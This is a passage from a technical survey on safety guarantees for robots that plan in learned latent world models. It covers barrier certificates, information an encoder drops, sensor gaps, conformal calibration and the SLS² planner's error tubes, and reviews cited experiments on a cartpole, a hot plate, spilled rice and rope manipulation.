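$$\dot x_2=-a\,x_2+b\,x_1 .$$

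Here $u$ is the action, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants, and a dot marks a rate of change. True safety, which is negative exactly when the robot has failed, is

$$\ell(x)=1-x_1-0.5\,x_2 .$$

Let $c=0$, so $x_2$ has no influence on $x_1$, and $a=-1$, so $x_2$ grows by itself. The controller applies no action. Two robots start at $x_1=0$. One has $x_2=0$ and stays there forever with a true safety of 1. The other has $x_2=0.01$, which grows to $0.01\,e^{t}$, so its true safety is $1-0.005\,e^{t}$. This robot fails after 5.3 seconds, and its true safety then keeps falling without limit.

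The latent state stays at zero for both robots. The latent model $\dot z=u$ is exact, so $\gamma=0$, and $h(z)=1-z$ satisfies the barrier inequality at every rate $\alpha$. But $h$ equals 1 for both robots, even though one is safe and the other fails.

A different choice of $h$ would not help. To certify safety, a latent function must never exceed true safety, so $h(E(x))\le\ell(x)$ at every state the system can reach. Both robots have $z=0$, so $h(0)$ would have to be at most $1-0.005\,e^{t}$ for every $t$, which is impossible because that bound decreases without limit as $t$ grows.

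The argument needs three conditions, and it breaks if any one of them fails:

- The dropped coordinate must be unobservable from the latent state. If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects how $z$ moves, and one can solve for it as $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$.
- It must be unstable. With a positive $a$, $x_2$ stays within a bounded range as long as $x_1$ does.
- True safety must be unbounded below along the fiber. Replace $0.5\,x_2$ with $0.5\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.5, and $h(z)=0.5-z$ becomes a valid certificate. The dropped coordinate still grows unseen, but it can cost at most 0.5.

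A corollary shows that a monitor cannot fix this problem if it reads only latent states and actions. It receives identical inputs from the two robots, so its output is identical too, however long its memory. The prediction error, for example, is zero for both. In later work, Mootz and colleagues point out that a failure classifier trained on the latent state has the same problem, since it must give the same score to a safe case and a hazard that share a latent state and action. The corollary does not cover monitors that use the camera images directly, and those images may still show what the encoder dropped.

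The same thing can happen in an ordinary control problem such as the cartpole. Suppose the track ends 2 meters from the center in each direction, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on where the cart is. In two simulated runs by Mootz and colleagues, the pole started at the same angle, and the latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout. One cart started at rest in the center and ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds. The other started 1.5 meters from the center, already moving, and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

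### How far safety can fall along a fiber

When the dropped information can do only limited damage, a guarantee is still possible at a price. Choose one reference state $x_z$ on each fiber, for example the half-full cup. The fiber defect is the most by which true safety can fall from there to another state on the same fiber:

$$D(z)=\sup_{\substack{x\ \text{reachable}\\E(x)=z}}\big[\ell(x_z)-\ell(x)\big].$$

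States safer than the reference and states the system never reaches do not count toward the defect, which is 25 degrees for the cup.

Suppose the barrier never exceeds true safety at the reference states, so $h(z)\le\ell(x_z)$. The model-error result already keeps $h$ above $-L\gamma/\alpha$. The true state may lie anywhere on its fiber, but its safety is lower than the reference's by at most $D(z)$, and therefore

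$$\ell(x_t)\ \ge\ h(z_t)-D(z_t)\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the worst defect over all reachable fibers.

Now suppose the two-variable system has a stable hidden coordinate, with $a=0.8$, $b=1$, $c=0$ and no action. Let $z=0.5$, and let $x_2$ start anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The barrier $1-z$ is 0.5, which equals true safety at the reference state $x_2=0$. Over time, $x_2$ approaches $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds 0.8, its largest possible starting value. The defect is $0.5\cdot0.8=0.4$, and true safety is at least $0.5-0.4=0.1$. This bound is tight because a robot that starts at $x_2=0.8$ has a true safety of exactly 0.1.

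As $a$ shrinks, the hidden coordinate settles further out, but the barrier's value is 0.5 in every case. At $a=0.5$, the coordinate approaches 1 and true safety approaches zero. At $a=0.25$, it approaches 2 and true safety ends at $-0.5$.

The general bound is a negative number, so by itself it only limits how badly the robot can fail. With $a=0.8$ again, a filter that merely keeps $h\ge0$ would let $z$ rise to 1. If $z$ stayed there, $x_2$ would settle at 1.25 and true safety at $-0.625$. To get a guarantee, the designer has to enforce the shifted barrier

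$$h(z)-\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big).$$

The model error can push this at most $L\gamma/\alpha$ below zero, so $h\ge\bar D$ and the true safety value is at least zero. In the example, the model is exact and the defect is 0.4, so the filter must keep $z$ at 0.6 or below. With that limit, $x_2$ is drawn toward 0.75 at most and never exceeds 0.8, so the defect stays at 0.4. A stricter filter can reduce the defect because it leaves fewer states reachable. As with the model-error margin, the barrier inequality must be rechecked at the new boundary.

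For most systems nobody can compute the worst state on every fiber, but the dynamics give a cruder bound. If the hidden coordinates start within $V_0$ of zero, contract at rate $a$, and are pushed by the visible ones by at most $\kappa$, they stay within $V_0+\kappa/a$ of zero. Two states on one fiber are then at most twice that distance apart. Multiplying this separation by how steeply safety changes along the fiber gives a bound on the defect. In the example the bound is $0.5\cdot2\cdot(0.8+0.5/0.8)\approx1.43$, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. It also exceeds the barrier's value of 0.5, so it cannot show that this robot is safe.

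### A test for linear systems

For linear dynamics $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ with encoder $z=Cx$, Mootz and colleagues give a test that an engineer can run before training any controller or barrier:

1. Find the directions that never show up in the latent state, now or later. These are the vectors $v$ with $Cv=0$, $CAv=0$, $CA^2v=0$ and so on.
2. Among them, find the modes that grow by themselves.
3. Check whether true safety changes along any of the growing modes.

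If it doesn't, the system is safety-detectable, so the defect is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions above carries over to the true state with a finite margin. If it does, no continuous latent certificate exists. Giving the controller memory doesn't change this, because two states that differ only in a hidden direction produce the same latent history.

When $c=0$, the two-variable system has one hidden direction, $x_2$. If $a<0$, $x_2$ grows and the system fails the test, unless safety doesn't depend on $x_2$. When $c$ is not zero, the system passes for any $a$, although the controller still has to keep $x_2$ bounded. Passing may have little practical use when $c$ is small. With $c=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the measured speed of $z$ causes an error of 1 in the reconstructed $x_2$ and 0.5 in true safety.

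The theorem assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and it excludes hidden modes that neither grow nor shrink. The cart's motion along its track is such a mode, because a cart with nothing acting on it keeps rolling. So the theorem doesn't cover it, and one has to examine its fiber directly. The impossibility half also requires a small ball of possible starting states, so that the robot can start slightly displaced along the hidden direction.

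### Encoders trained to keep the cart's position

A learned encoder seldom removes a coordinate completely. Mootz and colleagues therefore trained 60 small encoders that compress the cartpole's four state variables to two numbers, and estimated both margins for each encoder. All 60 learned to predict how the latent state changes and to imitate an expert controller. Half were also trained with a safety readout, a loss that penalized the encoder if a linear function of the latent state could not recover the cart's position. The 30 encoders with the readout used the same random seeds as the 30 without it, and all 60 trained on the same 40 runs of 8 seconds each.

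An estimated bound counts as non-vacuous if the barrier's largest value exceeds the sum of the two margins, since the bound would then give $\ell\ge0$ on some part of the track. One encoder without the readout let the cart leave the track and is excluded from the comparison.

| | Without readout | With readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
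| Model error, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Encoders with the readout had a slightly larger model error on average, so model error alone would have given no reason to prefer them. The fiber defects of the two groups, however, did not overlap. A typical encoder without the readout has a model-error margin of 0.195 and a defect of 0.803, which add up to nearly the barrier's largest possible value of 1. In the worst cases, one of these encoders gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the center and a cart about 1.5 meters out. The counts in the table are for $\alpha=4$, but the encoders without the readout had no usable bound at any of the four rates tried.

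The readout changed whether the engineer could have argued beforehand that the robots were safe, but it did not make them drive more safely. Of the 60 controllers, 59 kept the cart on the track, including 29 without the readout. The excluded encoder shows why having that argument might matter. In the run where its cart reached the end of the track, the barrier value was still 0.26.

These results support the fiber defect as a diagnostic, but they do not certify any of the encoders. To estimate the defect, the researchers compared recorded states whose latent states were nearly equal, searched along each fiber for less safe states, and kept the larger result. The estimate can be too low because the search can miss separate pieces of a fiber, or too high because the search can reach states that the system never does. The researchers also did not build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier.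 Every encoder took the physical state as input, and the true cart position was available as a training target, whereas a robot looking at a bag of candy has neither.

### Why prediction training drops unstable modes

Training did not require the encoders without a readout to keep the cart's position. Toso and colleagues show a worse possibility, that training can favor dropping exactly the quantities a controller has to correct. Their proof uses an encoder that keeps only the decaying modes of a linear system, discards the growing ones, and rescales the modes it keeps to have a spread of 1 in every direction. Predictions are then exact, because the decaying modes evolve independently of the growing ones. The anti-collapse penalty, which pushes latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution, is also at its minimum. Neither term in the loss depends on how the discarded modes behave.

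The data can make this outcome more likely. In one example from Toso and colleagues, one mode grows by 25% per step, another shrinks by 15%, and the latent state is a single number. The five-step recordings start with a typical deviation of 0.01 along the growing mode and 0.3 along the shrinking one. With no action applied, the growing deviation is still only about 0.03 at the end, against 0.13 for the other. It would become the larger of the two only after nine steps. An encoder trained with the standard loss on these data kept mostly the shrinking mode, and the controller designed from it failed to stabilize the system. Toso and colleagues argue that real recordings have the same bias, because a robot that avoids disasters spends little time in the large deviations that would reveal an unstable mode.

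For stabilization, the encoder must preserve every mode that doesn't decay, whether or not safety depends on it. If two robots, as in the earlier argument, start in states that differ only along a mode the encoder drops, the controller sends both the same actions, the difference never dies out, and at most one of them can come to rest. Safety-detectability is a weaker requirement because it lets the encoder drop a growing mode that doesn't affect safety.

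Their remedy is to make the robot's actions recoverable from the latent states. A second network receives the latent states at the start and end of a short window and must reconstruct all the actions in between. If it does so perfectly on sufficiently varied actions, the encoder can't have discarded any direction that the actions can reach within the window, at least in a linear system. Perfect reconstruction also requires at least as many latent dimensions as there are action values in the window. In the two-variable counterexample, the action moves $x_1$ and $x_1$ then drives $x_2$, so reconstructing two successive actions would force a two-dimensional encoder to keep $x_2$. The remedy doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps information about things the robot can't influence. Tilting a cup doesn't change how full it is until it spills, so the second network could reconstruct every arm movement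 even if the encoder discarded the liquid level.

The simulated tests used ten trials per setting. On a cartpole task with image observations, a standard linear controller designed from the latent dynamics balanced the pole in all ten trials with action reconstruction and in none after ordinary training. On a simulated two-legged walker, planning with action reconstruction moved the robot 9.15 meters on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.66 meters for the ordinary models.

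However, sampling planners, which search over action sequences, balanced the cartpole in at least nine of ten trials even after ordinary training. So those encoders had kept some information about the pole, and the linear controller failed because the model was wrong about small deviations near the upright position. Success with a sampling planner therefore doesn't show that a robot's latent state represents instability accurately.

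Frozen encoders did worse. No linear controller built on DINOv2, the image encoder behind the candy-bag filter, balanced the pole, with or without action reconstruction. Near the upright position, a small physical movement changed the DINOv2 embedding 22 to 26 times as much as it changed the state, and the latent dynamics could not represent the balanced pole as standing still. With iBOT, another pretrained encoder, the ratio was about 1, and action reconstruction raised the linear controller's success to ten out of ten. The encoders in these tests also received the cart's and pole's positions and speeds directly. When Toso and colleagues removed those measurements from the models built on iBOT, success fell to zero for every controller and planner. Apparently, the encoder could not get a usable estimate of speed from images alone over such a short time.

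### When the images don't show the danger

Sometimes the encoder leaves information out because the sensors never captured it. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built the simulated robot that stays on a hot plate when it has only camera images. The robot looks burnt only after it leaves the plate, so in the world model, leaving causes the failure. The safety filter therefore learned to stop the robot on the plate, where the damage isn't visible. When the robot also had infrared images, it drove off the plate in time.

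Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the current observation doesn't reveal whether the robot is safe now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but the robot can't predict it. For example, rice spilled from an opaque bottle is visible on the table, but a camera image can't show whether the bottle is full or empty before the robot tilts it.

To diagnose an estimation gap, they estimate how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label:

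$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)} .$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the label before seeing the observation $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation is useless for predicting the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. In practice, a simple linear classifier is trained on the frozen encoder's output, and its prediction loss on new data is used as an estimate of $H(Y\mid X)$. This can only underestimate the ratio, so a low value might mean that the classifier was too simple.

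The information ratio is a stricter measure than accuracy. If half of all cases are unsafe, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% probability to each answer scores only 0.53. In the hot-plate simulation, camera images allowed 86% accuracy, compared with about 70% for always answering "safe". The information ratio was 0.18 for camera images and 0.91 for infrared.

The test for prediction gaps is to run the world model 16 steps ahead without new observations and compare the predicted safety outcome with the real one. A good overall score can hide these gaps. In the rice task, a model with only a camera had an $F_1$ score of 0.988, and one that also had a touch sensor in the gripper scored 0.991. Based on the published error rates, the two models disagreed on only about 1% of rollouts, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right three times as often.

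The hardware test for estimation gaps used a Franka arm that holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must lift it before the wax overheats. An infrared camera supplied the ground truth, with failure defined as an average brightness above 0.75 in the wax region. Ordinary camera images scored 0.22 on the information ratio, and infrared images scored 0.80. Kim and colleagues trained three filters, one of which used infrared images in training but only the ordinary camera at run time. Its world model received ordinary camera images and had to reconstruct both those and the infrared images.

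| Sensors in training | Sensors at run time | Lifted the pan | Infrared brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Camera and infrared | Camera and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Camera and infrared | Camera | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

Training with an infrared camera taught the filter that lifting the pan prevents overheating, which the filter trained on ordinary camera images alone did not learn. It did not teach the filter when to lift the pan. The encoder's information ratio was only 0.15, no better than before, because the ordinary images don't show heat and no training target can change that. The filter compensated by intervening early on average, but that average was only about one standard deviation below the failure threshold, so some interventions may come late. Acting early does little harm with a pan of wax, but a robot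 whose task requires getting close to the limit would need the infrared camera at run time.

For the rice, the remedy was a stricter threshold. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills from a filled bottle and noted the highest failure probability the model had predicted for each. They then used conformal calibration to set the threshold so that the filter should let through at most 12% of actions that lead to a spill. The camera-only model had predicted far too low a probability for some of the spills, so its filter had to refuse any action with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more. With touch added, the threshold was 24%.

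In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 14%, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, which is harmless to tilt, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. So the calibrated camera-only filter treats most bottles as if they were full. The $\tanh$ example uses the same solution, where the certificate covers the worst state on the fiber, and it works here because a bottle can hold only a limited amount of rice. The 12% target is also loose. Lowering it to 1% by the same method would require at least 99 recorded spills, and the camera-only filter might then refuse nearly every motion.

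The experiments used tasks in which the missing quantity was known and a sensor could measure it. In a cluttered kitchen, an engineer may not know what to measure. Both diagnostics also require labels for the failures that the robot has trouble detecting.

### Uncertainty that better sensors reduce

An older line of work also deals with robots that don't know their exact state, and it is easy to assume that its methods cover dropped information as well. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that each camera image comes from exactly one true state. In the language of this section, every fiber is a single point. The robot's only problem is that its learned estimate $\hat x$ of that state is off by up to $\varepsilon$. The barrier condition then has to hold at the estimate with something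 to spare:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(\hat x)+\varepsilon\,\big(L_1+L_2\|u\|\big),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $L_1=1$, $L_2=0.5$ and an action of size 2, the extra margin is 0.4. Larger actions need more, because their effect depends on a state that the robot knows only roughly.

The margin shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so better data directly reduce it. Dean and colleagues model the estimation error as the sum of a part that depends on the distance to the nearest training images and a noise part that falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many images near a state halve the noise part. In their Segway simulation, which used an estimator trained on 800 images, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust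 one. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later tested the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

If the uncertainty is large enough, no margin is enough to guarantee safety. Suppose the arm estimates the top-heavy cup's tilt as zero, but the estimate is only accurate to within 6 degrees. If the true tilt is 6, it will double to 12, and the arm must apply a correction of $-2$ or lower to keep it within 10 degrees. If the true tilt is $-6$, the correction must be $+2$ or higher. The arm could easily handle either tilt if it knew which it was, but no single action is safe for both. The largest uncertainty that a margin can cover for this cup is 5 degrees.

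*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) introduces robust barrier functions that do not require the designer to know the size of the uncertainty in advance. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses the problem of running out of safe actions. In its simulation of a two-variable system whose state is uncertain by 0.5 in each coordinate, a controller that picks a safe action whenever one exists still reaches a region where none does. The paper adds further barriers that confine the system to states where at least one action is safe for every state the estimate allows. These barriers exclude part of the original safe set, and the theory assumes that actions can be arbitrarily strong, which the arm's 10-degree limit would violate.

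*From Points to Sets* carries bounded uncertainty about the state into the latent space. It surrounds the estimated state with a box of possible states and computes a set that contains all their encodings. It then uses the barrier's lowest value over that set. For a linear barrier, this is the value at the set's center minus the set's spread in the barrier's direction.

In the test, a simulated quadrotor had to carry a hanging load through a gate. It succeeded in all five scenarios when safety was judged by the whole set, in one when it was judged by the single estimated state, and in two when a fixed margin of 0.031 was added to that estimate. The fixed margin was too small for vertical clearance, where the average spread was 0.070, and too large for the swing of the load, where it was 0.006. Of 3,324 barrier evaluations, 135 were positive at the estimated state but negative somewhere in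 the set. Five scenarios are few, and the guarantee does not yet extend to the quadrotor itself, because the latent model's worst error of 2.46 is larger than the margins can cover.

None of this detects a coordinate that the encoder drops. In the two-variable system, suppose the robot's estimate gives $x_1$ exactly but $x_2$ only to within ±0.8. The encoder maps that whole range to the single point $z=0.5$. The resulting latent set has zero width, so nothing is subtracted from the barrier value, which stays at 0.5.

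## Planning with calibrated error bounds

If the encoder keeps everything that safety depends on, and the one-step prediction error has a calibrated bound, a planner can use that bound to work out where the robot might be at every step of a plan. It can then accept the plan only if all of those places are safe. Nath and colleagues built such a planner, SLS², which chooses actions from camera images.

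### A latent state small enough to track errors in

SLS² has to follow how each possible error spreads through the rest of the plan, so it needs a small latent state. Its encoder turns an image into 12 numbers for two of the tasks, moving a cube and moving a rope, and into 5 for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. To capture speed, the planner's state also contains the change since the previous image:

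$$s_t=[\,z_t,\ z_t-z_{t-1}\,].$$

For the cube and the rope, $s$ has 24 numbers, and a matrix describing how an error in $s$ affects a later $s$ has 576 entries. In the candy-bag model, $s$ has 98,304 numbers, so the matrix would have nearly ten billion entries.

Training uses five-step rollouts, and the loss compares all five predictions with the encodings of the recorded images. On Reacher, with no safety constraint, the planner reached the goal in 83.5% of trials after this training, compared with 24.5% after training on single steps. With a model that read two past frames instead of using $s$, it reached the goal in 1% of trials.

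### Calibrating the errors, the obstacle and the familiar region

The prediction errors $e$ whose score $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ is at most the threshold $q$ from the calibration described earlier fill an ellipsoid. If $\Sigma=LL^\top$, every error in it has the form $\sqrt q\,L\,w$ for some vector $w$ of length at most 1. Only the Reacher test used a network that adapts $\Sigma$ to the state. The cube and rope tests used a fixed $\Sigma$, so the planner allowed for the same errors in every state.

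A learned classifier $c(z)$ represents the obstacle and should be positive for allowed states. Nath and colleagues trained it on images from the simulator, which provides the correct labels, and then calibrated it using only images that violate the constraint. Each of these images gets the score $\max\{0,c(z)\}$, which is zero if the classifier rejects it. The threshold $\eta$ is the conformal quantile of these scores, and the planner treats a state as safe only if $c(z)\ge\eta$. With 99 violating images and a target of 10%, $\eta$ is the 90th smallest score. If the classifier rejects 80 of the images and wrongly accepts 19, $\eta$ is the tenth smallest of the 19 positive scores.

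The planner must also stay in an in-domain region, an ellipsoid that holds about 90% of the held-out latent states and is meant to keep the robot where the calibration errors are representative. But an ellipsoid can contain regions with no data. If all the recorded cup tilts lie near $-8$ or 8 degrees, an interval around their mean that covers 90% of them also includes 0, where there are no recordings. The anti-collapse penalty, which favors a Gaussian distribution, makes such gaps less likely.

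### Planning the reactions along with the motion

System level synthesis, the method behind SLS², plans a motion together with the robot's reactions to errors along the way. The reactions matter because errors can grow, as they do with the top-heavy cup. Its learned dynamics are $1.9x+a$ in degrees, and the prediction error is at most 0.9 degrees for tilts up to 9 degrees. If the arm carries out a fixed list of actions without measuring the tilt, the cup can be 0.9 degrees from the plan after one step, then 2.6, 5.9 and 12 degrees after the next three.

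If the arm now measures the tilt at each step and corrects by 1.4 times the deviation from the planned tilt, old deviations shrink by half, since $1.9-1.4=0.5$. The largest possible deviations at successive steps are 0.9, 1.35, 1.58 and 1.69 degrees, and they never exceed 1.8 degrees. The intervals extending this far on either side of the planned tilts form the reachable tube.

A planner could search for the best correction factor at each step. But the effect of the first error two steps later contains the product $(1.9-\kappa_1)(1.9-\kappa_2)$, where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the factors, and longer plans contain longer products. System level synthesis avoids the products by making the effects themselves the unknowns. Let $\Phi^s_{k,j}$ be the effect of the error at step $j$ on the state at step $k$, and $\Phi^a_{k,j}$ its effect on the action. They must satisfy

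$$\Phi^s_{j+1,j}=\sqrt q\,L_j,\qquad \Phi^s_{k+1,j}=A_k\Phi^s_{k,j}+B_k\Phi^a_{k,j},$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the slopes of the learned dynamics with respect to the state and the action, at the planned point. For a given plan, these equations are linear in the unknowns. In the cup example, the first error moves the tilt by up to 0.9 degrees and the next action by $-1.26$, which leaves $1.9\cdot0.9-1.26=0.45$ degrees one step later.

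The tube at step $k$ consists of the planned state $\bar s_k$ plus every possible sum of these effects. For all of it to count as safe, the planned state needs a higher score than $\eta$:

$$c(\bar s_k)\ \ge\ \eta+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big\|\nabla c(\bar s_k)^\top\Phi^s_{k,j}\big\| .$$

$c$ depends only on the $z$ part of the state. The sum is the half-width of the tube, in units of the classifier's score. If the cup's tilt must stay below 8 degrees, the plan may reach only $8-1.69\approx6.3$ degrees at step 4. Without corrections, the tube would be too wide for any plan to pass.

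The planner tightens the action limits in the same way. The arm can correct the cup by at most 10 degrees, and reacting to errors may take up to $1.4\cdot1.8\approx2.5$ degrees of that, which leaves about 7.5 degrees for the plan.

After each action, SLS² encodes a new image and plans again. To save time, it improves the previous solution once per step instead of optimizing until it converges.

### What the theorem covers

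Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and actions of a $T$-step plan all stay in their tubes. They divide the failure budget among the steps, as before, so all $T$ errors lie in their ellipsoids with at least this probability. Every error then has the form $\sqrt q\,L\,w$ that the tube already allows for. The proof requires three conditions:

- The errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors.
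- The error ellipsoid at the state the robot actually reaches fits inside the one the planner used, which it computed at the planned state.
- Deviations from the plan follow the linear equation with $A_k$ and $B_k$.

With a fixed $\Sigma$, as in the cube and rope tests, the ellipsoid is the same everywhere, so the condition on its size always holds. The condition may fail on Reacher. For example, if the network predicts a spread of 0.10 at the planned state and 0.15 where the arm ends up, the tube is too narrow even if the calibration is correct.

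The linear equation is only an approximation, because the learned dynamics are a neural network. If the network's curvature adds $0.2$ times the squared deviation, a deviation of 0.5 produces an extra error of 0.05 at the next step. SLS² includes no margin for this error. It also linearizes the classifier, except in the cube task, where the classifier is already linear.

The theorem also covers only a single plan, whereas the robot makes a new one after every action. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) introduced the method that SLS² builds on, for robots that can measure their physical state but have to learn its dynamics. It shows that with replanning, the failure probabilities of the executed steps add up. If a ten-step plan has a failure budget of 10%, each step gets 1%, and after 100 executed steps the bound on the failure probability reaches 100% and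 no longer guarantees anything. The recorded cube episodes lasted up to 100 steps. In the rope test the budget was 40%, and Nath and colleagues do not specify whether it applied to a step or a plan. Even if it covered a whole ten-step plan, the bound would reach 100% after 25 steps.

A classifier with a separate calibration guarantee handles obstacles, which do not appear in the theorem. If a new violating image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the classifier wrongly accepts it with probability at most its own chosen level. But the planner looks for states the classifier accepts. As long as the tube holds, every violation is one the classifier missed, so the violating images the robot sees can't be a random sample of all violating images.

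How often this happens depends on where the robot goes. Suppose the classifier accepts every allowed state and misses 10% of violating ones. If one candidate state in ten violates the constraint, 1.1% of the accepted states do. If half of them violate it, as might happen close to an obstacle, the share rises to 9.1%. A planner that searches for high scores can raise it further. The sum of the tube's and the classifier's failure probabilities therefore doesn't bound the probability of a physical failure.

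### When the margin changes the errors

The exchangeability condition is hard to meet because, as noted earlier, a new margin changes the robot's plans and with them the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which this makes a safe robot unsafe. The state $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The model and the truth are

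$$\text{model: }\ \dot x=a,\qquad \text{truth: }\ \dot x=-(1+x)\,a,$$

so the model has the direction of the action wrong.

Suppose the engineer collects calibration data for one second with the constant action $a=-0.5$. This moves the real robot away from the edge, so every calibration run is safe. The 90% quantile of the largest error per run is 2.07. A barrier filter with this margin requires $a\ge 2.07-\alpha x$. At the edge, where $x=0$, the action must be at least 2.07, so the true system leaves the safe set at that speed or faster. The error there is at least 4.13, twice the calibrated margin, because the margin was measured under the constant action and the filter chooses different actions.

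To address this, they change the controller gradually. They bound how much the error can grow in one update, add that amount to the threshold, and recalibrate with data from the new controller. The approach builds on *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which deals with the same circularity when a pedestrian reacts to the robot. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead divides the inputs into regions and enlarges the error bound within each one. It assumes that a new controller changes which states the robot visits but not the distribution of errors at any given state.

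Srinivasan and colleagues accept that the errors aren't exchangeable and subtract a penalty. They give more weight to calibration cases close to the planned state. The probability of a safe 15-step plan is then at least

$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big(\delta_k+2m_k+\text{tube term}_k\big),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the chosen failure probability for step $k$, and $m_k$ is the weighted average distance between the error distributions at the calibration points and at the planned point. The tube term grows with the size of the tube, because the robot may be anywhere inside it. With a total budget of 10%, a mismatch of only $m_k=0.01$ costs another 30 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 60% before the tube term. The engineer has to assume how fast the error distribution changes from place to place, since there are few data from unfamiliar places to measure it with.

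In one of their simulations, a car started outside its training data. At first, its prediction errors lay outside the calibrated ellipsoids, and they fell inside only as the car added new measurements to the calibration set. The penalty correctly indicates that early coverage may be poor, but the planner doesn't compute it or use it to widen the tubes. In a harder test with a simulated quadcopter, their planner succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for a planner without error bounds.

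### Tests on the arm, the cube and the rope

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, with 35 combinations of start and goal for each. On Reacher, the second joint must avoid a range of angles in which the arm folds back on itself. In the cube task, the gripper must stay below 9 centimeters after grasping the cube. In the rope task, two arms carry a rope over a bump without touching it. The table gives the share of trials without a violation:

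| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |
| Reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| Constraint without tubes | 100% | 25.00% | 77.78% |
| Constraint without tubes, with in-domain region | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |

The two bottom rows give the clearest evidence that the tubes can improve safety. Both planners use the same latent model, classifier and in-domain region, but only SLS² adds the tubes' extra margin for prediction errors. On the cube, this margin raised the share of safe trials from about three in ten to 33 of 35. (The percentages for the planners without tubes correspond to 36 trials, such as 11 of 36, not the stated 35.) On Reacher, the tubes had no safety advantage because the simpler planner and the filter never violated the constraint either.

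The in-domain region made no clear difference. With it, the planner without tubes did better by two trials on the cube and worse by three on the rope. The test starts and goals resembled the training data, so the region could still help in less familiar surroundings. The calibration data came from the same expert rollouts that trained the models, and a model's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new data.

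Nath and colleagues retrained the reachability filter of Nakamura and colleagues in their own latent space. On the rope, the filter was safe in 13 trials, compared with 19 for the planner with no constraint. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two bottom rows because the filter ran with its buffer $\epsilon$ set to zero by default. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 for the candy bag, and a larger buffer might have helped here.

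The extra margin slightly reduces the number of finished tasks. On the rope, SLS² reached the goal in 88.57% of trials, compared with 91.67% for the planners without tubes. But it had the highest rate of trials that were both safe and successful, at 88.57%, compared with at most 69.44% for those planners. Planning took 0.36 seconds per step on the cube and 0.65 on the rope. Since the training data for both tasks contain 20 steps per second, a real robot would have to move much more slowly or wait for its planner.

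All three constraints concern things the camera can see and the arms largely control. The tests therefore provide little evidence about candy sliding inside a bag, or about a hazard that the encoder discards. For Push-T, where the robot must make and break contact with the block, the state needed 144 numbers. Nath and colleagues tested the planner on this task only without safety constraints.

The hardware trial also provides no evidence about the tubes, because the robust constraints were switched off. Two KUKA arms stretched a real rope until it matched a goal image, which shows that the latent model is good enough to plan with.

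Seo and Bajcsy (2026) report hardware results for a related idea in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. They argue that a set of nearby latent vectors can include physically impossible outcomes, and that a robot that guards against those becomes too cautious. In their example, a simulated car's steering sometimes reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing, but an unrestricted latent disturbance can still make the model predict a turn into the obstacle.

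Seo and Bajcsy measure how far a disturbed prediction departs from the original by the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. For a Gaussian prediction with spread $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $d$ gives a divergence of $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A shift of 0.2 gives 2 when the predicted spread is small ($\sigma=0.1$) and 0.125 when it is large ($\sigma=0.4$). If the spread stays the same, limiting the divergence restricts the shifted mean to an ellipsoid like the one in SLS². The larger difference from SLS² is that Seo and Bajcsy also exclude predictions unlike the training data, and then calibrate the resulting set.

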